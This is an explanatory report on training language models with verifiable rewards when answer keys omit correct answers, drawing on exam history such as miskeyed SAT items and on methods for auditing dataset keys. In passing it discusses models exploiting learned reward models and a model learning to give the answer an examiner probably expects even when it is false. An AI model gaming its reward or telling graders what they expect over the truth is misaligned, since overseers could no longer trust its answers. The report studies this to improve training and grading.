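# Training language models by reinforcement learning when the answer key omits correct answers

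## How one stored answer becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models, developers now often set the score by a simple comparison between the model's answer and one that someone wrote down beforehand. This works for questions with one right answer, but many questions have several. For example, Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland are all correct answers to "Name a country that borders both France and Germany." If the answer key lists only Switzerland, a model that answers "Belgium" gets the same score as it would for a wrong answer such as "Brazil".

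The stored answer is called the reference answer, and a dataset's reference answers make up its key. "Belgium" is an alternative answer, meaning one that is correct but differs in substance from the reference answer. The border question is not unusual. In *A²Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) found more than one valid answer for 27.6% of the training questions in MuSiQue, a widely used set of questions that each take several lookups to answer.

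### Where the reward comes from

An older way of scoring a language model's outputs is to have people compare pairs of them, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences and use its predictions as the score. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training an open language model, kept the same training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, a program that returns a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Tulu 3* called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and applied it to math problems and to instructions where a program can check whether the model followed them.

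*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, made the approach popular. According to *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* in Science News, the models tried different approaches to mathematics and coding problems and received 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek's developers chose fixed rules because they had observed that models learn to exploit a learned reward model during large-scale training. A rule that compares one boxed number with another leaves less to exploit, so anyone who proposes to loosen strict matching has to address the risk of exploitation.

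Researchers then applied the same kind of reward to factual questions. *Search-R1* (2025) trained models to use a search engine and rewarded them only when the final answer exactly matched the stored one. Theoretical work usually allows for more than one correct answer. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) gives each question a set of correct answers and defines the goal as making the model give an answer from that set often. For the border question, the set contains three countries, under every name they go by. An exact-match reward with a single stored answer replaces that set with one string, so every other correct answer earns nothing.

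### One training step

The training program picks the border question and has the model answer it several times. Five attempts per question are enough for some projects; *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 64. The attempts differ because a language model chooses each word at random, according to a set of probabilities. In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model the policy, meaning its probabilities over possible answers, and training shifts those probabilities.

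Each attempt contains some reasoning and then a final answer in a marked place. A program cuts out the final answer, tidies up details such as capitals and punctuation, and hands it to the checker, which compares it with the reference answer. With exact matching against "Switzerland", five attempts might come out like this:

| Final answer | True? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | yes | 1 |
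| the Swiss Confederation | yes | 0 |
| Belgium | yes | 0 |
| Luxembourg | yes | 0 |
| Austria | no (it borders Germany only) | 0 |

Four of the five answers are true, but only one earns a reward. Belgium and Austria receive the same reward, so no later training step can recover the difference between them from the rewards.

Next the program uses the rewards to update the model. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. An earlier method trained a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average instead. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage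 less probable. Here "Switzerland" has a positive advantage, and the other four have equal negative advantages.

Training affects the whole attempt, including the reasoning. When only the final answer is scored, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt. Suppose an attempt correctly states that Belgium borders France to the south and Germany to the east, then concludes "Belgium", which the answer key omits. Training may then make the correct reasoning less likely, along with the conclusion.

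Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, point out that a group of attempts contributes nothing to the update if they all get the same score, however many of the answers were wrong. A model that answers only "Belgium" and "Luxembourg" therefore doesn't change. When "Switzerland" appears in the same group as "Belgium", the update makes "Belgium" less likely. Random sampling will eventually produce such a group from any model that knows some geography.

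Training then moves on to other questions and later returns to this one. If "Switzerland" keeps scoring higher than the other answers, eventually every attempt gives that answer and scores 1, and the rewards on this question stop changing the model. Some training recipes slow this down with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, while others, including the one in *A²Search*, omit the penalty. In either case, the average reward on this question can rise a lot without the model learning any geography.

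### Three ways to reject a correct answer

"The Swiss Confederation" is an equivalent answer, meaning the reference answer in other words, units or notation. Rejecting it is a checker error. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of such rejections in mathematics, including an inequality where the key has an interval, "n" where it has "N=n", and a decimal comma where it has a point. Some cases are arguable, such as counting 85.71 as a correct version of 600/7, since a strict examiner might want the fraction. The remedy is a checker that recognises equivalent answers, whether through more rules, symbolic algebra or a language model acting as judge. Listing aliases in the key also helps, though nobody can foresee every phrasing.

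Other rewards give partial credit. Jayadas and colleagues gave credit for the words that an answer shares with the reference answer. Their small model did worse with exact match alone than with either version of this word-overlap credit, even when they measured success by exact match. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model on science and mathematics exam questions, gives half the reward when the model states the text of the right multiple-choice option but the label doesn't match. Neither method would give credit for "the Swiss Confederation", which shares no word with "Switzerland".

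Rejecting "Belgium" is a different problem, which a better checker will not solve. Xu and colleagues define the checker as a function that returns 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Belgium is not equivalent to Switzerland, so even a flawless checker would return 0. The fault is in the key, which omits correct answers, or in the question, which asks for any country when its author will accept only one. Someone has to add Belgium and Luxembourg to the key, or rewrite the question until only one answer fits ("... and does not belong to the European Union").

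When Zhang and colleagues collect missing answers, they distinguish different wordings of the same answer from different answers. Their procedure merges "NDZ" with "Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma" because both names refer to the same person. It records a separate alternative only when the meaning differs and other language models judge that the evidence supports it.

Now suppose the author had typed "Austria". The reference answer is then wrong, so "Switzerland" scores 0 and "Austria" scores 1. A better checker would apply this error more consistently. Adding "Belgium" to the key would give that answer a score of 1, but "Austria" would still score 1 too. To fix the error, someone has to look up the fact and correct the entry, or discard the question.

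Zhu and Kang (2026) encountered all three faults in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and treated each one differently. Earlier researchers had built a set of supposedly wrong answers to mathematics problems to study training on bad data. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of these answers and found that 8 were right. In some cases the key had recorded only one of several valid answers, so they had the language model GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem. In others the checker had failed to recognize the same answer in a different format, so they used GPT-5 to judge whether answers were equivalent. For a dataset of database queries with wrong reference answers, one author proposed a correction and a second verified it independently, and they repeated this until the correction passed.

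Zhu and Kang think engineering can often fix checker faults, and they see wrong annotations as the lasting bottleneck. An incomplete key seems to fall between the two. A capable model can quickly supply the missing answer "Belgium", but someone first has to suspect that it is missing. The training log doesn't reveal the gap, because it records 0 for an equivalent answer, an alternative answer and a wrong answer alike.

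### Errors a model can learn from

In this report, "grader" means the answer key, checker and scoring rule together, since the fault can lie in any of them. Papers often use "verifier" for either the checker alone or all three. A false negative is a correct answer that the grader rejects, and a false positive is an incorrect answer that it accepts. "Belgium" is therefore a false negative even though the checker worked as intended, and a wrong reference answer produces both kinds of error. These terms depend on what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, note that the designer chooses this, for example by deciding whether to accept a right answer reached by bad reasoning. For the border question, any true final answer counts as correct.

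Changing a matching rule to accept more correct answers can also make it accept wrong ones. *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (2026) describes training a model to answer questions about sound recordings. Exact matching would give "The child is in a quiet indoor room" a score of zero because the key had "Quiet indoor room", so the researchers accepted any response that contains the stored string. Applied to the border question, this rule would also accept "Austria, because Switzerland does not touch France", although both the answer and the reason are wrong.

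A grader's error rate matters less than one might expect. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random from systematic errors. Among equally correct answers, a random error does not depend on the question or on what the answer says. For example, a server might lose one comparison in twenty, whatever the text, and record a 0. With a complete key, this would happen to "Switzerland" as often as to "Belgium", and the model could not avoid it by rewording its answer. A systematic error does depend on the question or the answer. If the server fails mainly on long answers, the failures look like noise on a dashboard but are systematic, because the model can avoid them by giving shorter answers.

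A missing alternative causes a systematic error, because "Belgium" scores 0 on every pass through the data. The model can learn to avoid such an error, and Egashira and colleagues observe that the rates of systematic errors can change during training for this reason. Once the model has stopped saying "Belgium", the grader no longer rejects any correct answers to the border question. A developer who audits the grader only at the end of training, on the model's own outputs, will therefore miss the error.

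### Narrowing, falsehood and the examiner

The rest of this report is about whether reinforcement learning on a narrow answer key teaches a model to guess what the examiner expects. Two possible harms need to be discussed separately, because it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for the other.

Narrowing is the loss of some correct answers in favour of another correct one. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, argue that training toward a single correct answer can suppress other correct answers, until the model repeats one dominant answer. How much this matters depends on who is asking. A quiz player loses nothing by always hearing "Switzerland". In Puri and colleagues' medical example, a patient has abdominal pain and a fever, and both a blood count and a urine test would be appropriate. A model that only ever suggests the blood count gives worse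 advice, even though that suggestion is correct.

The other harm is that the model learns to state something false. A wrong reference answer causes this directly, because a key that lists "Austria" rewards the model for answering "Austria". A key that is merely incomplete rewards only true answers to the border question, and a model that stops answering "Belgium" as a result has not become less honest.

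Besides the word "Switzerland", the model may have learned a habit confined to this question, or it may have learned to estimate which answer the question's author probably had in mind. Both would produce the same output and earn the same reward here, so the training record doesn't show which one it learned. The difference matters when an author has probably made a mistake. If the author of a question likely believes that Austria borders France, a model with the narrow habit can still give a true answer, while a model that estimates the author's answer may say "Austria". It could have learned to do this from an answer key in which every entry was true.

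## Writing the question and the key: what human examinations teach

Exam boards dealt with answer keys that omit correct answers long before anyone trained a language model, and they have a routine for it. They narrow the question, list the answers that earn a mark, try that list on real candidates' answers, train the markers, look for suspicious statistics and hear appeals. Even so, a few wrong or incomplete keys have been used in scoring, and newspapers have reported them. Examinations also offer some evidence of how narrow marking affects candidates, since at least some of them study how the examiner marks as well as the subject.

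### Narrowing the question

The question about a country that borders both France and Germany seems to have three correct answers, but a candidate could also argue for "the Netherlands". The Netherlands borders Germany in Europe and France on the Caribbean island of Saint Martin, where the north is French and the south, Sint Maarten, belongs to the Kingdom of the Netherlands. If "country" means a sovereign state, the answer is correct, because the kingdom borders both. But the kingdom also calls its own parts countries, and in that sense the answer is wrong, because the Netherlands proper doesn't touch France and Sint Maarten doesn't touch Germany.

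An examiner who anticipates this can ask for "a sovereign state that borders both France and Germany in Europe", which leaves three answers and little room for dispute. Excluding members of the European Union would leave only Switzerland, but the question would then also test knowledge of EU membership. A candidate who knows the map well could get it wrong for not knowing which countries are members, and someone with no knowledge of the map could get the mark by remembering that Switzerland stayed out. It may be better to ask for all three countries, with a mark for each, or to accept any of them.

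Sometimes one more word in the question would have made the key complete. Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT* reproduces an October 1980 item from the SAT, an American college admission test then produced by the Educational Testing Service (ETS). The item asked which of five rows of numbers contained the square of an integer and the cube of a different integer. ETS intended the row 3, 8, 6, 9, 7, because 9 is 3² and 8 is 2³. Michael Galligan, a 17-year-old in New York, noticed that the row 5, 4, 3, 8, 2 also works, because 4 is (−2)², 8 is 2³, and −2 and 2 are different integers. If the question had specified positive integers, only the intended row would have worked.

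ETS rescored the item. In New York State, 20,000 of 87,000 scores rose by an average of 10 points, and between 40 and 50 more students won state scholarships. The item had the same flaw as the border question. The reference answer was true, but so was the rejected alternative, and the item's author had probably never thought of negative numbers.

### From the mark scheme to the marker

When candidates write their own answers, the board needs a mark scheme, meaning the instructions that markers apply. In British school examinations, mark schemes commonly list the creditable answers, rule on some near misses, and add a line such as "accept any other valid response". A scheme for the original border question might look like this:

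| Candidate writes | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Luxembourg or Switzerland | 1 | Each borders both |
| The Swiss Confederation, or a recognisable misspelling | 1 | Same country, different words |
| The Netherlands | 1 | Saint Martin; give 0 if the question says "in Europe" |
| Austria | 0 | Borders Germany only |
| Belgium and Austria | 0 | Listing several guesses earns nothing |
| Any other valid response | 1 | Refer to a senior examiner if unsure |

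Under the catch-all line, the marker judges an answer against the world instead of a list, so the line works only as well as the marker's knowledge. Without the explicit ruling on the Netherlands, a marker who had never heard of Sint Maarten would reject that answer while another might accept it, and the candidate's mark would depend on who read the script. A sensible board has markers refer doubtful answers upwards, makes one ruling on each, and sends it to every marker, including those who have already marked some scripts.

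A list of accepted answers without a catch-all can omit correct ones, as the College Board's did in May 2019. Compass Prep's *How A Compass Student Raised 50,000 SAT Scores* (2019), by the tutoring firm that reported the mistake, describes a question that asked students to write in a possible median for 50 whole numbers. A histogram showed only how many numbers fell into each range. The first three bars held 12, 9 and 9 numbers, so the 25th and 26th were both in the third bar, between 10 and 14. With an even count, the median is the average of the two middle values. The key accepted only 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, as though the two middle values had to be equal. But they could be 12 and 13, for example, which gives a median of 12.5. The key omitted four of the nine correct answers: 10.5, 11.5, 12.5 and 13.5.

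The College Board corrected the key within about two weeks of releasing the scores, and admitted in a letter to students that the original key "did not include all the correct answers". It didn't publish the number of students affected. Compass guessed 25,000 to 50,000, partly from assumptions about how many students had got the question wrong for other reasons. The examiners knew that several answers were correct and had tried to list them. They would have done better to write down the rule (any average of two whole numbers from 10 to 14) and generate the list from it.

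Trying the scheme on real scripts exposes some of these gaps, because candidates think of answers that committees don't. The International Test Commission's official standard, *ITC Guidelines for Quality Control in Scoring, Test Analysis, and Reporting* (Allalouf, 2011), recommends piloting the whole scoring process for a new test. Without a pilot, the board should treat the first sitting as a trial run. For open answers, examiners should collect real responses that illustrate each level of the mark scheme and use them to train the markers. They should also be ready to change the scoring instructions after seeing the data.

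Standardisation then helps markers score consistently. Under Allalouf's guidelines, markers train and show that they are competent before they mark real scripts, and they work independently of one another. If the budget allows, two people mark each answer; otherwise a second person marks a sample, perhaps a tenth. Supervisors monitor the marking as it happens, retrain or replace anyone whose marking drifts from the standard, and bring in an experienced marker when two marks are far apart. A computer may score open answers only if prior research justifies it and a person monitors the results.

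These practices make marks consistent, but not necessarily correct. If a marking scheme omits a correct answer, such as the Netherlands, two well-trained markers will both reject that answer, and their agreement will be high. High agreement between markers is therefore poor evidence that a key is complete.

### Looking for items that strong candidates miss

After candidates have answered, a board can check the key without knowing the subject. Analysts calculate each item's difficulty, from the share of candidates who get it right, and its discrimination, which measures how strongly success on the item correlates with success on the whole test. Allalouf notes that a miskeyed item often looks hard and may have negative discrimination, because the candidates who know most avoid the keyed answer. A "wrong" option that many candidates choose is another clue, since it may be correct.

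These checks are better at finding a false reference answer than a missing alternative. Suppose the border question offers Switzerland, Belgium, Austria and Italy, with only Switzerland keyed. A hundred strong candidates split evenly between Switzerland and Belgium, while a hundred weak ones guess evenly among all four. The strong group gets 50 right and the weak group 25, so the item looks hard but sound. If the author had keyed Austria instead, the strong group would get none right and the weak group 25, and the item would stand out. An analyst can still find the missing alternative by counting the responses to each option, because half of the strong group chose Belgium. But if the strong candidates all happen to think of Switzerland first and choose it, their responses won't show that Belgium is also correct.

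Very high discrimination can also be a bad sign. *Item discrimination*, subtitled "when more is worse", describes items that give able people an extra advantage by also measuring a second, unwanted trait that correlates with ability. If strong candidates are also better at guessing what the examiner wants, an item that rewards such guessing will separate strong from weak candidates very well, and a board that picks its items by discrimination will keep it.

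### The pyramids and the rolling circle

In October 1980, 830,000 American students took the Preliminary Scholastic Aptitude Test (PSAT), a shorter relative of the SAT. One item showed two pyramids, one with a triangular base and one with a square base, whose triangular faces were all equilateral and the same size. Students had to say how many exposed faces the solid would have if a triangular face of one pyramid were placed against a triangular face of the other.

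ETS's answer was seven, because the pyramids have four and five faces and the two that are joined disappear. Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, had answered five. In two places, a face of one pyramid lines up with a face of the other to form a single flat face, which leaves five. The angles that meet there are about 70.5 and 109.5 degrees, which add up to 180. Lowen had scored 48 out of 50 and, according to Time's *Crumbling the Pyramids*, built a model to prove that he should have scored 49.

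ETS conceded and, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer*, changed almost 250,000 scores at a cost of $110,000. The item had also appeared on an SAT in 1979. Math Lair notes that ETS raised the scores of students who had taken that test a year before applying to college, but not those of students in their final year, who had presumably already received their admissions decisions.

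Then Lawrence Denenberg, a doctoral student at Harvard, got eight by placing one pyramid inside the other. An ETS spokesman, James Braswell, agreed that this was also correct but refused to credit it because the test was meant for the general student, not for mathematics professors. Another official admitted that candidates were supposed to assume solid shapes, although the question didn't say so. ETS had some reason to refuse. Of the several hundred thousand teenagers who took the test, most of those who chose eight had presumably miscounted, and a multiple-choice sheet couldn't show which ones had reasoned correctly. Crediting eight would have created many false positives to remove very few false negatives.

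Wainer (1981), in *Pyramid Power*, examined the responses of nearly all 830,000 PSAT candidates and concluded that even detailed analysis of a sample that large would have given no clue to the error in the key. Presumably too many good students had made the same mistake as ETS. Item statistics compare the key with strong candidates' answers, so they can't detect an error that both share.

One question on the May 1982 SAT omitted the correct answer from its options. Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982) prints the question. Circle A has a third of the radius of circle B and rolls around the outside of it. How many revolutions will A have made when its centre first returns to its starting point? The options were 3/2, 3, 6, 9/2 and 9, and the key had 3, because B's circumference is three times A's. That would be right if A rolled along a straight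 line as long as B's circumference, but going around B adds one more turn, so the correct answer is 4.

The extra turn comes from the path of A's centre. If A has radius r, its centre travels around a circle of radius 4r, a distance of 8πr. A rolling circle turns once for every 2πr that its centre moves, so A makes four turns. Someone who counts turns relative to the line joining the two centres will get three, because that line goes round once. Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers (1983), in *Was There One Distractor Too Many?*, call the question ambiguous because it didn't specify a frame of reference. They examined the answers of more than 100,000 candidates, ran two small studies with a physical model, and found that almost nobody had noticed the omission. According to Scientific American, three of the 300,000 candidates reported the problem.

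No option was correct, so the College Board threw the question out, rescored the mathematics section and warned 3,000 colleges to expect new results. The Associated Press reported that scores would move 10 points up or down. Scores could fall because students who had chosen 3 lost credit for it. Two decades later, the College Board dropped a flawed PSAT writing item after a teacher challenged it, but that time it raised almost 500,000 scores and lowered none (Li, 2003, *PSAT scores raised to fix error*).

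Dropping a question is quick and treats everyone alike, but it discards what the question measured. If ETS had dropped the pyramid item, Lowen would have got no credit for seeing something the examiners had missed. Adding the missing answer to the key gives credit to the people who were right, provided the board can tell who they were.

### Who gets to appeal

These errors came to light largely because candidates could see the key. A 1979 New York "truth in testing" law required publishers of admission tests to let candidates obtain the questions, their own answers and the answer key. Math Lair credits the law with the discovery of both 1980 errors. The Christian Science Monitor's *Daniel in the examiners' den* pointed out that the pyramid mistake emerged in ETS's first round of disclosure, and asked how many earlier errors had gone unnoticed. The number is unknown, but finding an error in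 the first round suggests there may have been others before it.

Challenging a question has since become routine. Allalouf advises boards to decide in advance who has the final word when a candidate proves that a question meant to have one answer has others, and to keep a document they can use to defend the scoring of every item. The *GCSE (9 to 1) Qualification Level Conditions and Requirements*, from the exams regulator Ofqual, set deadlines for requesting reviews of marking and appeals in England's main school examination at 16. On its *Test Questions Error or Ambiguity* form, the College Board asks candidates who think a question had several correct answers to list them. It gives them four days and warns that it may hold their scores while it investigates, which must deter some people.

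Even a generous appeals process depends on whoever spots the error being confident enough to appeal. The tutor who found the missing 12.5 in 2019 was a former project manager at a rival test, yet he first asked colleagues what he had overlooked, and they wondered the same thing. Candidates and tutors learn to trust the key because it is nearly always right, which makes its errors harder to see. A model in training can't appeal, so someone has to audit the key in advance.

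### How common are bad questions?

National tests go through far more review than the examinations a medical school writes for its own students. *Faculty development programs improve the quality of Multiple Choice Questions items' writing* summarises the best-known study of such in-house examinations. Downing (2005) assessed four examinations given to American medical students and found that 46% of the questions broke at least one standard rule of item writing. If the examiners had removed those questions, 10–15% of the students who failed would have passed.

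Later counts are no lower. *Do item-writing flaws reduce examinations psychometric quality?* found flaws in 55.8% of the items it examined, *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* in 71.2%, and *Postexamination item analysis of undergraduate pediatric multiple-choice questions exam* in 73.8% of its single-best-answer questions. These rates include flaws that don't make the key faulty. In the 55.8% study, nearly all the flaws in question wording were negative phrasing ("Which of these is NOT..."), and about half of the flaws in the options were answers of unequal length. A question with either flaw can still have exactly one right answer. Overlapping options, which are more likely to produce two right answers, made up about a tenth of the option flaws.

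Flawed questions don't always hurt the same students, either. Downing's result implies that they caused some students who deserved to pass to fail. Earlier work cited in the faculty-development study found that removing flawed questions would have let fewer weak students pass and raised the scores of strong ones. Both can be true, because awkward wording confuses students who know the material, and careless answer options give the answer away to students who don't. Downing's figure shows that poor questions can change who passes, but it doesn't estimate how many correct answers a key rejected, which someone building a reward would want to know.

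### Hoffmann's deeper student

Banesh Hoffmann, a mathematical physicist at Queens College in New York, thought the damage fell on students who understood the subject well. In *Testing* (1961), he took sample questions that ETS had written for a College Board booklet and argued that they became harder the more a student understood. His book *The Tyranny of Testing* (1962) made the argument famous, though The Harvard Crimson's *Multiple Choice Tests Attacked* observed that it reprinted liberally from his earlier articles.

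One question was why a glass prism splits white light into a spectrum. The intended answer was that light of different wavelengths refracts by different amounts. Another option was that white light is a mixture of many frequencies. Each gives part of the reason, and Hoffmann thought the second was more fundamental because it was Newton's great discovery. He concluded that for good students the question measured mainly "understanding of the workings of the mind of the test maker".

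A second question asked which process does not take place when gasoline burns in an engine, and the keyed answer was "conversion of matter to energy". A student who understands E = mc² knows that the energy released corresponds to a tiny loss of mass, and so finds no correct option. A third asked why potassium loses electrons to light more readily than lithium. The keyed answer was that potassium's outer electron is farther from the nucleus. Hoffmann replied that it is farther away because potassium has more electrons, and that potassium has more electrons because it has more protons. Both of these explanations were among the options, and both were more fundamental than the keyed answer.

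ETS's first defence, which Hoffmann quotes at length, was unsuccessful. On the gasoline question, it argued that a superior student should realise that the question belongs to classical chemistry, where the loss of mass is too small to measure. On the potassium question, it denied that having more electrons puts the outer electron farther from the nucleus, since calcium has one more electron than potassium but holds its outer electrons closer. But calcium is outside the family of metals that the question was about. Hoffmann pointed out that if such elements count, the keyed answer fails too, because krypton's outer electron is farther out than potassium's but krypton doesn't give up electrons more readily.

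The better reply came in 1962 from Frank Fornoff, a chemist who prepared science tests at ETS. In *Objective Tests*, he conceded that Hoffmann was right about one necessary condition for a spectrum. But a mirror receives the same white light and produces no spectrum, so the keyed answer comes closer to a full explanation. The instructions told students to choose the best answer, and Fornoff argued that a test without such judgements would favour people with good memories. He also disclosed that ETS had quietly fixed the gasoline option years earlier, after Hoffmann complained, by changing it to "conversion of energy to matter" from the 1957 edition on.

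Fornoff also had data from ETS, which had tried the original gasoline question on about 400 first-year college students and studied 300 of the answer sheets. Only two of the 60 students in the top fifth left the question blank, though Fornoff took Hoffmann to predict that superior students would do so. Three times as many students in the top fifth as in the bottom fifth chose the keyed answer. Only five of the top 60 missed the potassium question.

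The potassium figures are good evidence that the question worked for most students. The gasoline figures are weaker evidence than Fornoff suggests. Among the top 60 students, 27 chose "decomposition", 11 chose "reduction" and two left the question blank, so at most 20 chose the keyed answer. More of the best students chose a wrong answer than the official one, which under Allalouf's guidelines would be a reason to review the item. The two blanks prove little, because a student who sees no correct option can still work out which one ETS wants and mark it. Hoffmann's complaint also concerned a rare kind of student, who would hardly affect an average over 60 people. Fornoff acknowledged a technical objection to using the pretest itself to identify the superior students, but he thought that few tests go wrong badly enough for it to matter.

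His broader defence was that one bad question doesn't spoil a test, just as a few stray points don't invalidate a curve drawn through many laboratory measurements. Scores on carefully prepared science tests correlated at 0.60 or more with teachers' grades, and in some colleges they predicted first-year grades as well as the whole school record did. This is a fair defence of using a test to rank applicants, since bad questions partly cancel out in the total. It is much less reassuring when the same questions are used to train a model, because each bad question also affects what the model learns, and a sound question about Portugal does nothing to restore the probability of "Belgium" on the border question.

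### What candidates learn

Hoffmann and Fornoff agreed more than either admitted, since both described a student who chooses an answer by working out what the examiner expects. Fornoff wrote that the rare student who has gone far beyond the textbook will recognise the context of a question and answer accordingly, and he regarded this as ordinary good sense. Hoffmann thought that a student who picked the gasoline answer in this way was putting expediency above scientific integrity, and he asked what such tests were training students to do.

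Interpreting a question is a different skill from predicting the examiner's mistake. Someone who takes the gasoline question to be about school chemistry is interpreting it, and under that interpretation the keyed answer is true. People do the same when they assume that a question about France's neighbours means the ones in Europe. A candidate predicts a mistake and reproduces it if they work out that the rolling circle turns four times, find no 4 among the options, and mark 3 because the examiner probably forgot the extra turn. Most people who marked 3 just believed it was right, but an examiner can't tell the two groups apart from their answer sheets.

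The journalist David Owen described the experience from the candidate's side. In a language item about a diner and some soup, he found three of the four options funny and apt, but ETS wanted the drab fourth. He argued that students have to resist answering by their own sense of what is right and remember that the "best" answer may be neither good nor correct. He describes his reasoning well, but his account covers only one person.

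Psychologists call the general skill test-wiseness, meaning the ability to use features of a test or the testing situation to get a higher score. Millman, Bishop and Ebel's 1965 analysis included a category for considering the test maker's intent. Much of the rest is ordinary tactics, such as managing time or ruling out options known to be wrong and guessing among the others. Rogers and Yang reported in 1996 that candidates who combine partial knowledge with such skills can score higher. Badly written items help them. In the study that found 71.2% of items flawed, two of the most common faults were implausible wrong options and a correct option that was the longest. A candidate can exploit the second fault by learning to pick the longest option, without thinking about the person who wrote the test.

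Carolyn Miller and Malcolm Parlett's *Up to the Mark* (1974) comes closest to studying examiner-guessing. From interviews with a small group of final-year students at the University of Edinburgh, they distinguished three types. "Cue-seekers" actively tried to find out from staff what would come up and what the examiners liked. "Cue-conscious" students noticed hints but didn't seek them, and "cue-deaf" students relied on hard work. The cue-seekers tended to get the best degrees and the cue-deaf the worst.

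This supports the idea that attention to the examiner can go along with high marks. It doesn't establish that the attention produced the marks, since cue-seekers may also have been more able, more ambitious or more at ease with their lecturers. It is even weaker evidence about narrow marking. These students were preparing for university finals, where examiners read extended answers and can credit an argument they didn't expect, so cue-seeking evidently doesn't need a one-answer key. A student who finds out that a lecturer cares about a topic also has a reason to study it, and the result doesn't imply that cue-seekers wrote things they believed to be false.

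To show that narrow marking teaches students to guess what the examiner wants, a researcher would have to randomly assign similar students to narrow or generous marking for a term, then give both groups a question whose author has clearly made a mistake. If more of the narrowly marked students gave the author's mistaken answer despite knowing it was wrong, that would support the claim. None of the work described here used a design close to this. It shows that some people can work out what answer an examiner wants, and that doing so earns marks on some questions. This makes the claim plausible but doesn't show that narrow marking causes the behavior.

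Human candidates also learn about examiners in ways that a model in training usually doesn't. ETS's *constructed response guidelines* recommend telling test takers which aspects of their answers will count and, where possible, showing them the rubrics and sample responses. Students can then study the examiner's preferences openly and have less need to infer them. But a student who sat the SAT before New York's disclosure law received only a score for the paper, without learning which answers had lost marks. GRPO scores each of a model's attempts separately, so the model gets far more practice at whatever the key rewards than any cue-seeker in Edinburgh had.

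## Auditing the keys of AI datasets

Exam boards find suspect questions by looking for ones that strong candidates miss. Dataset developers can likewise look for questions that strong language models miss, and they can have the models attempt every question many times. Both methods work better for finding wrong reference answers than for finding correct answers that the key omits.

### How to audit a key

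An auditor has several models, preferably from different developers, answer each question a few times, then groups answers that mean the same thing. The best questions to check first are those where the models agree with one another but not with the key. For these questions, either the key has a fault or the models share a mistake.

This agreement is stronger evidence when the answer is hard to guess. On a question with four options, two models can easily pick the same wrong one. In FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built it, aimed to keep the chance of guessing an answer correctly below 1%. Two models that reach the same wrong number there have probably made the same reasoning error. Such shared errors do happen, as when almost everyone gave the same wrong answer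 about the rolling circle.

Experts then answer the question without seeing the key, because someone who has seen it may look for reasons to accept its answer. Once they have answered, the auditor shows them the reference answer and the models' answer, without saying which is which, and asks whether each is correct. Without this second step, the audit would often miss an incomplete key. An expert who writes "Switzerland" for the border question agrees with the key, and may think of Belgium only when someone mentions it.

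The auditor can now classify the question. The key is wrong if its answer is false on every reasonable reading. The question has several correct answers if the reference answer and at least one other are correct. The question is unclear if the right answer depends on something it leaves open, such as whether "country" means a sovereign state. Otherwise the key is sound, and any model that disagrees with it is wrong.

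Suppose a key has 1,000 questions. The models agree with one another against the key on 80 of them, and experts check all 80. They also check random samples of the other questions. With invented but plausible counts, the audit might look like this:

| Models' answers | Questions | Checked | Wrong key | Several correct answers | Unclear question | Sound key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with one another against the key | 80 | 80 | 24 | 20 | 12 | 24 |
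| Differ from one another | 220 | 55 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 40 |
| Agree with the key | 700 | 100 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 88 |
| Estimate for the whole key | 1,000 | 235 | 47 | 107 | 46 | 800 |

The auditor gets the last row by scaling the counts in each sample up to the size of its group. For wrong keys, that gives 24 + 4 × (220/55) + 1 × (700/100) = 47.

Of the 80 suspicious questions, 56 (70%) are faulty. The rate for the whole key is only 20%, so using the first figure as the key's error rate would be a large overestimate. The suspicious questions also include only about half of the wrong keys and a fifth of the questions with several correct answers. Most of the omitted alternatives are in questions where the models agreed with the key. The random samples are therefore worth checking, although small ones give rough estimates. One wrong key in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero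 to about 5%, or up to 38 of the 700 questions.

### How many questions have several answers?

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) reports an early count of ambiguous questions among those that people had typed into Google. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to a question and rewrote the question to fit each one. More than half of the 14,042 questions were ambiguous. For example, the first Harry Potter film "came out" on 4 November 2001 if the question is about the London premiere, and on 16 November if it is about the general release.

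That is about twice the 27.6% that Zhang and colleagues found in MuSiQue, but the two figures measure different things. People type short queries that leave out details, and each reading of an ambiguous query may have only one correct answer. But the border question has three correct answers even when everyone reads it the same way.

Translation exercises allow far more answers. In *Simultaneous Translation and Paraphrase for Language Education*, Mayhew, Bicknell and colleagues describe a 2020 competition for research teams run by Duolingo, the language-learning company. Duolingo released English sentences with the translations into five languages that it accepted from learners. An average sentence had several dozen accepted translations in Vietnamese and more than 300 in Japanese. The counts grow quickly because small choices multiply. In Portuguese, "Is my explanation clear?" can begin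 with or without an article and use either of two verbs for "is", which already makes four translations.

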